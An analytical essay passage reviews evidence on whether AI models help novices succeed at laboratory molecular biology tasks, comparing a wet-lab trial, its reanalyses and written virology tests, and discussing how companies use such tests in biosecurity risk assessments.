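The results for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

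| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059), and it was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%, p = 0.025). This is modest evidence, because it is one of several comparisons and excludes people who dropped out. The group with models also completed this task about six days sooner on average. Across four of the tasks, a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

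Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that models make novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is fairly good evidence that models don't triple novices' success rates, but it is compatible with a doubling or with no effect.

Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Both groups did much worse, but the ratio between the two predictions, 2.25, lies within the trial's interval. The trial is thus stronger evidence that the forecasters underestimated how hard the work was than that they overestimated how much models multiply a novice's chances.

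### Wrong advice and newer models

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest work is a study of the original trial's records by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* examines the DNA task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before they began the manual work. A model should be able to help with these choices because they require no manual skill.

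In the group with access to models, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many people had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). The lower figure had made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

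If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who had one, about 25 of the 77 people would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose a workable plan may also be better at the manual work. And 17 of the 29 still failed, so good advice wasn't enough.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models do not make. The older models also did much worse on badly written questions. This is good evidence that a novice would get better advice today, but it is still unknown how much more often novices would succeed with that advice.

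### Why both results can be correct

The trial differs from the written tests by adding a person and moving the work into a laboratory. A third study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), helps to separate the effects of these two changes. In it, novices worked on eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, with or without access to models from roughly the same period as the trial's.

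On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large effect.

But people often did worse with a model than the model did alone. On a related test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. Users miss some of the information a model could provide when they ask the wrong question or reject a correct answer. This can lower the score even without laboratory work, which adds obstacles that a model is less able to help with.

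An invented example shows how much the manual work can matter. Suppose a novice with the internet finds a workable plan 40% of the time and can carry out a workable plan 15% of the time. The novice then succeeds 6% of the time. A model that raises the first figure to 80% doubles the success rate to 12%, but even a model that always provided a perfect plan couldn't raise it above 15%. The same model would look like a large improvement on a written test of planning.

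Researchers disagree about how long a lack of manual skill remains an obstacle. Jia and colleagues argue that a person can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or in weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. If so, practice would gradually raise the 15%, and good advice would matter more in a long project than in an eight-week trial. They base this mainly on their own laboratory experience. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the internet group grew cells, many more than the trial's researchers had expected. But very few people in either group managed the harder tasks.

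### Reasons to distrust each result

#### The trial

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

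The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph could help a model identify what went wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used models more didn't do better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. A determined person with months to practise, or someone with some university training in biology, might get much more out of a model.

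The work in the trial was also easier than a real project would be, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and did some tasks that Hong and colleagues had simplified. The success rates therefore don't show how often novices could complete a real project. It is also unclear whether these features made the models' effect look larger or smaller.

#### The written tests

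The Virology Capabilities Test has an unusual format that affects how its scores should be read. Each question lists several statements, between 4 and 10 in Zhang and colleagues' version, and an answer counts only if it identifies exactly the correct ones. If someone judges each of $k$ statements correctly with probability $q$, independently, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = q^k$$

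To get a question right, a test-taker must judge all five of its statements correctly. Someone who judges about 74% of statements correctly therefore gets 22% of questions right, and someone who judges about 85% correctly gets 44%. In the test's first results, the experts scored close to the lower figure and the leading model close to the higher one. The model's score was twice the experts', but its advantage on each statement may have been much smaller. The format does make guessing harder, since random guesses get all five statements right only about 3% of the time.

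The experts also worked under artificial conditions. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask colleagues for help, as they might in a real laboratory. A model that outscores them on the test may still be less useful than an experienced supervisor who can look at the equipment.

Choosing an answer from a list is also easier than producing one. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, adds that finding an error planted in a published procedure is different from helping a user whose experiment has failed. The user may not know which details matter and may leave out the one that explains the failure. In a written test, an expert has already chosen the relevant details and described them in the correct terms.

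The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for only the 107 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test that don't need images. These results can't be compared directly with scores on the whole test, and they don't measure how well the model interprets what a user sees in the laboratory.

### Ruling out a risk and establishing it

Companies can use written tests to rule out a risk if the knowledge being tested is necessary for it. Let $U$ mean that a model gives novices dangerous uplift and $K$ that it has expert knowledge. If $U$ requires $K$, then

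$$U \Rightarrow K, \quad \text{so} \quad \neg K \Rightarrow \neg U.$$

A model needs the knowledge to provide the uplift, but the knowledge isn't enough, because the user also has to get it from the model and apply it in a laboratory.

Real tests are less certain than this, but the asymmetry remains. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model has a 10% chance of giving dangerous uplift. Suppose also that 95% of models that give such uplift score above experts, as do 70% of those that don't, because many models have extensive knowledge of biology. A score below experts would then reduce the 10% to about 2%, while a score above them would raise it only to about 13%.

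One of the trial's organisers writes, in lessons published by METR (2026), that companies could until recently help rule out risks by showing that their models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the tests alone no longer settle whether a model poses those risks. The Virology Capabilities Test stopped being useful for ruling out risks long before saturation. A score of 54% leaves plenty of room to compare models, but it is far too high for a company to use in arguing that a model is safe.

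A model can score below experts and still know much more than a novice could easily find out. Novices with only the internet scored about 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model that scored 15% would do much better than them but worse than experts. A low score can also result from poor elicitation or refusals. To account for refusals, OpenAI reports one version of its tacit knowledge score that counts every refusal as correct. That version probably overstates what the model knows, so a low score on it is stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

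Companies have added safeguards in response to high scores without waiting for proof of uplift. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in biological and chemical capability although it scored below the expert baseline on two of the four tests. But for cyber, the company says a model must excel on all its tests to be rated High. In July 2026, OpenAI also treated all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest, as High in biology and chemistry. This caution makes sense when a mistake could be catastrophic, but such a rating isn't evidence that novices can do dangerous work with these models.

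Evaluators have to observe people to establish uplift, which gives them the criterion evidence that written tests lack. METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year to check how useful the written tests are, while companies keep using those tests for each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, which isn't possible for open-weight models.

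A clear trial result would still have to be translated into a level of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That seems reasonable, because most people who could do the work would never want to cause an outbreak.

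Laboratory work may also come to depend less on manual skill. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of laboratory work by itself, using harmless organisms and an advanced, well-equipped facility. A novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less in such a facility, though few novices would have access to one. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would indicate a worrying level of uplift.
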